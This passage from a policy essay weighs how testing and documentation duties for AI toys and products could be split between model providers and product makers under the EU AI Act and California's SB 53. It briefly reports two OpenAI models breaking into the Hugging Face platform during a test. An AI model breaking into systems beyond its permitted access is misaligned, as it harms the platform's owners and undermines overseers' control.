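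Exposure could determine how much testing a maker has to do. Every maker might have to run and publish a basic test, but pay for an outside evaluation only after selling 10,000 toys, when it would cost $5 a toy. By then, up to 10,000 children would have played with a toy that only its maker had checked. For a toy that can't spend money or unlock doors, that risk may be acceptable if it lets small companies stay in business.

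A restaurant would need far less, because it could test its AI's answers about allergies in an afternoon and already has to know what is in its food.

### What falls between the two

Some failures aren't clearly the responsibility of either the toymaker or the model provider. A toy bear's instructions for lighting a match are unsafe because the listener is three, but they aren't a dangerous capability in Amodei's or the AI Act's sense, since any adult knows how to light one. The toymaker seems responsible, but it can't retrain the model, and the provider could truthfully say that it never saw the toy. The toymaker's instructions to the model may also stop working after forty exchanges, for reasons that only the provider can investigate.

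One way to narrow this gap is to require the provider to publish what the toymaker can't easily find out, such as how well the model follows a system prompt after an hour of conversation, whether anyone has tested it with young children's speech, and how much notice customers will get before a newer model replaces it. The Commission's list of required documents mainly covers intended tasks, technical details and training data, and doesn't clearly include any of these. A toymaker that ignored this information would then be clearly at fault, as would a provider that published incorrect information.

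Open-weight models leave a larger gap. Providers of free, open models generally don't have to give product makers the AI Act's documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, and once a studio has downloaded a model, the provider can no longer monitor its use. If the studio were responsible for both the model and the product, it would have to test its wizard character for knowledge of biological weapons, which a studio with two employees can't do. Testing such a model before release would be more sensible, because nobody can recall it afterwards. Article 55 already requires this for the strongest open models, but the ones in toys may well fall below the systemic-risk threshold.

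Resellers, which may have supplied the models FoloToy offered after its suspension, also complicate the division of duties, which works only if the provider and the toymaker each know who the other is. The law could require a reseller to pass the provider's documents to the toymaker and the toymaker's name to the provider.

### Thirty-six people in Brussels

The provider's half is easier to enforce, because only a few dozen companies train leading models, while anyone who can pay for access to one can make a talking toy. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit with these powers has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It sent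 its first formal requests for information on 24 August and has opened a complaints channel for companies that build on other companies' models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A toymaker could complain there if its provider didn't give it proper documents.

Thirty-six people might keep up with a few dozen providers, but they couldn't test every toy. In Europe, that job belongs to national authorities, which enforce most of the rules on products. According to Gao, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission whom to contact about enforcement by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. Europe is therefore much less ready to oversee product makers than to oversee providers.

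California's attorney general enforces SB 53, which also requires the state to set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents, according to CalMatters. A parent could report a toy rabbit that talks about sex, but that almost certainly wouldn't count as a critical safety incident. She could complain to the shop or, once the moratorium starts, perhaps sue the toymaker. If the same model said the same thing through a burger kiosk, she would have only the general consumer laws that predate AI kiosks.

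Governments could extend Amodei's idea of licensed testers from frontier models to toys, which could ease the shortage of staff. The testers would need to be independent of the companies that pay them, and somebody would still have to choose which toys to examine.

Regulators also depend heavily on what companies tell them. When two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. If officials learn about a break-in at a major AI platform that way, they are unlikely to hear from a small toymaker that its toy has said something harmful. They will probably keep learning about such incidents from groups like PIRG that buy the toys and talk to them. Providers' terms can obstruct such tests, so a law that divided the duties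 should give outside testers a clear right to check compliance with both sets.
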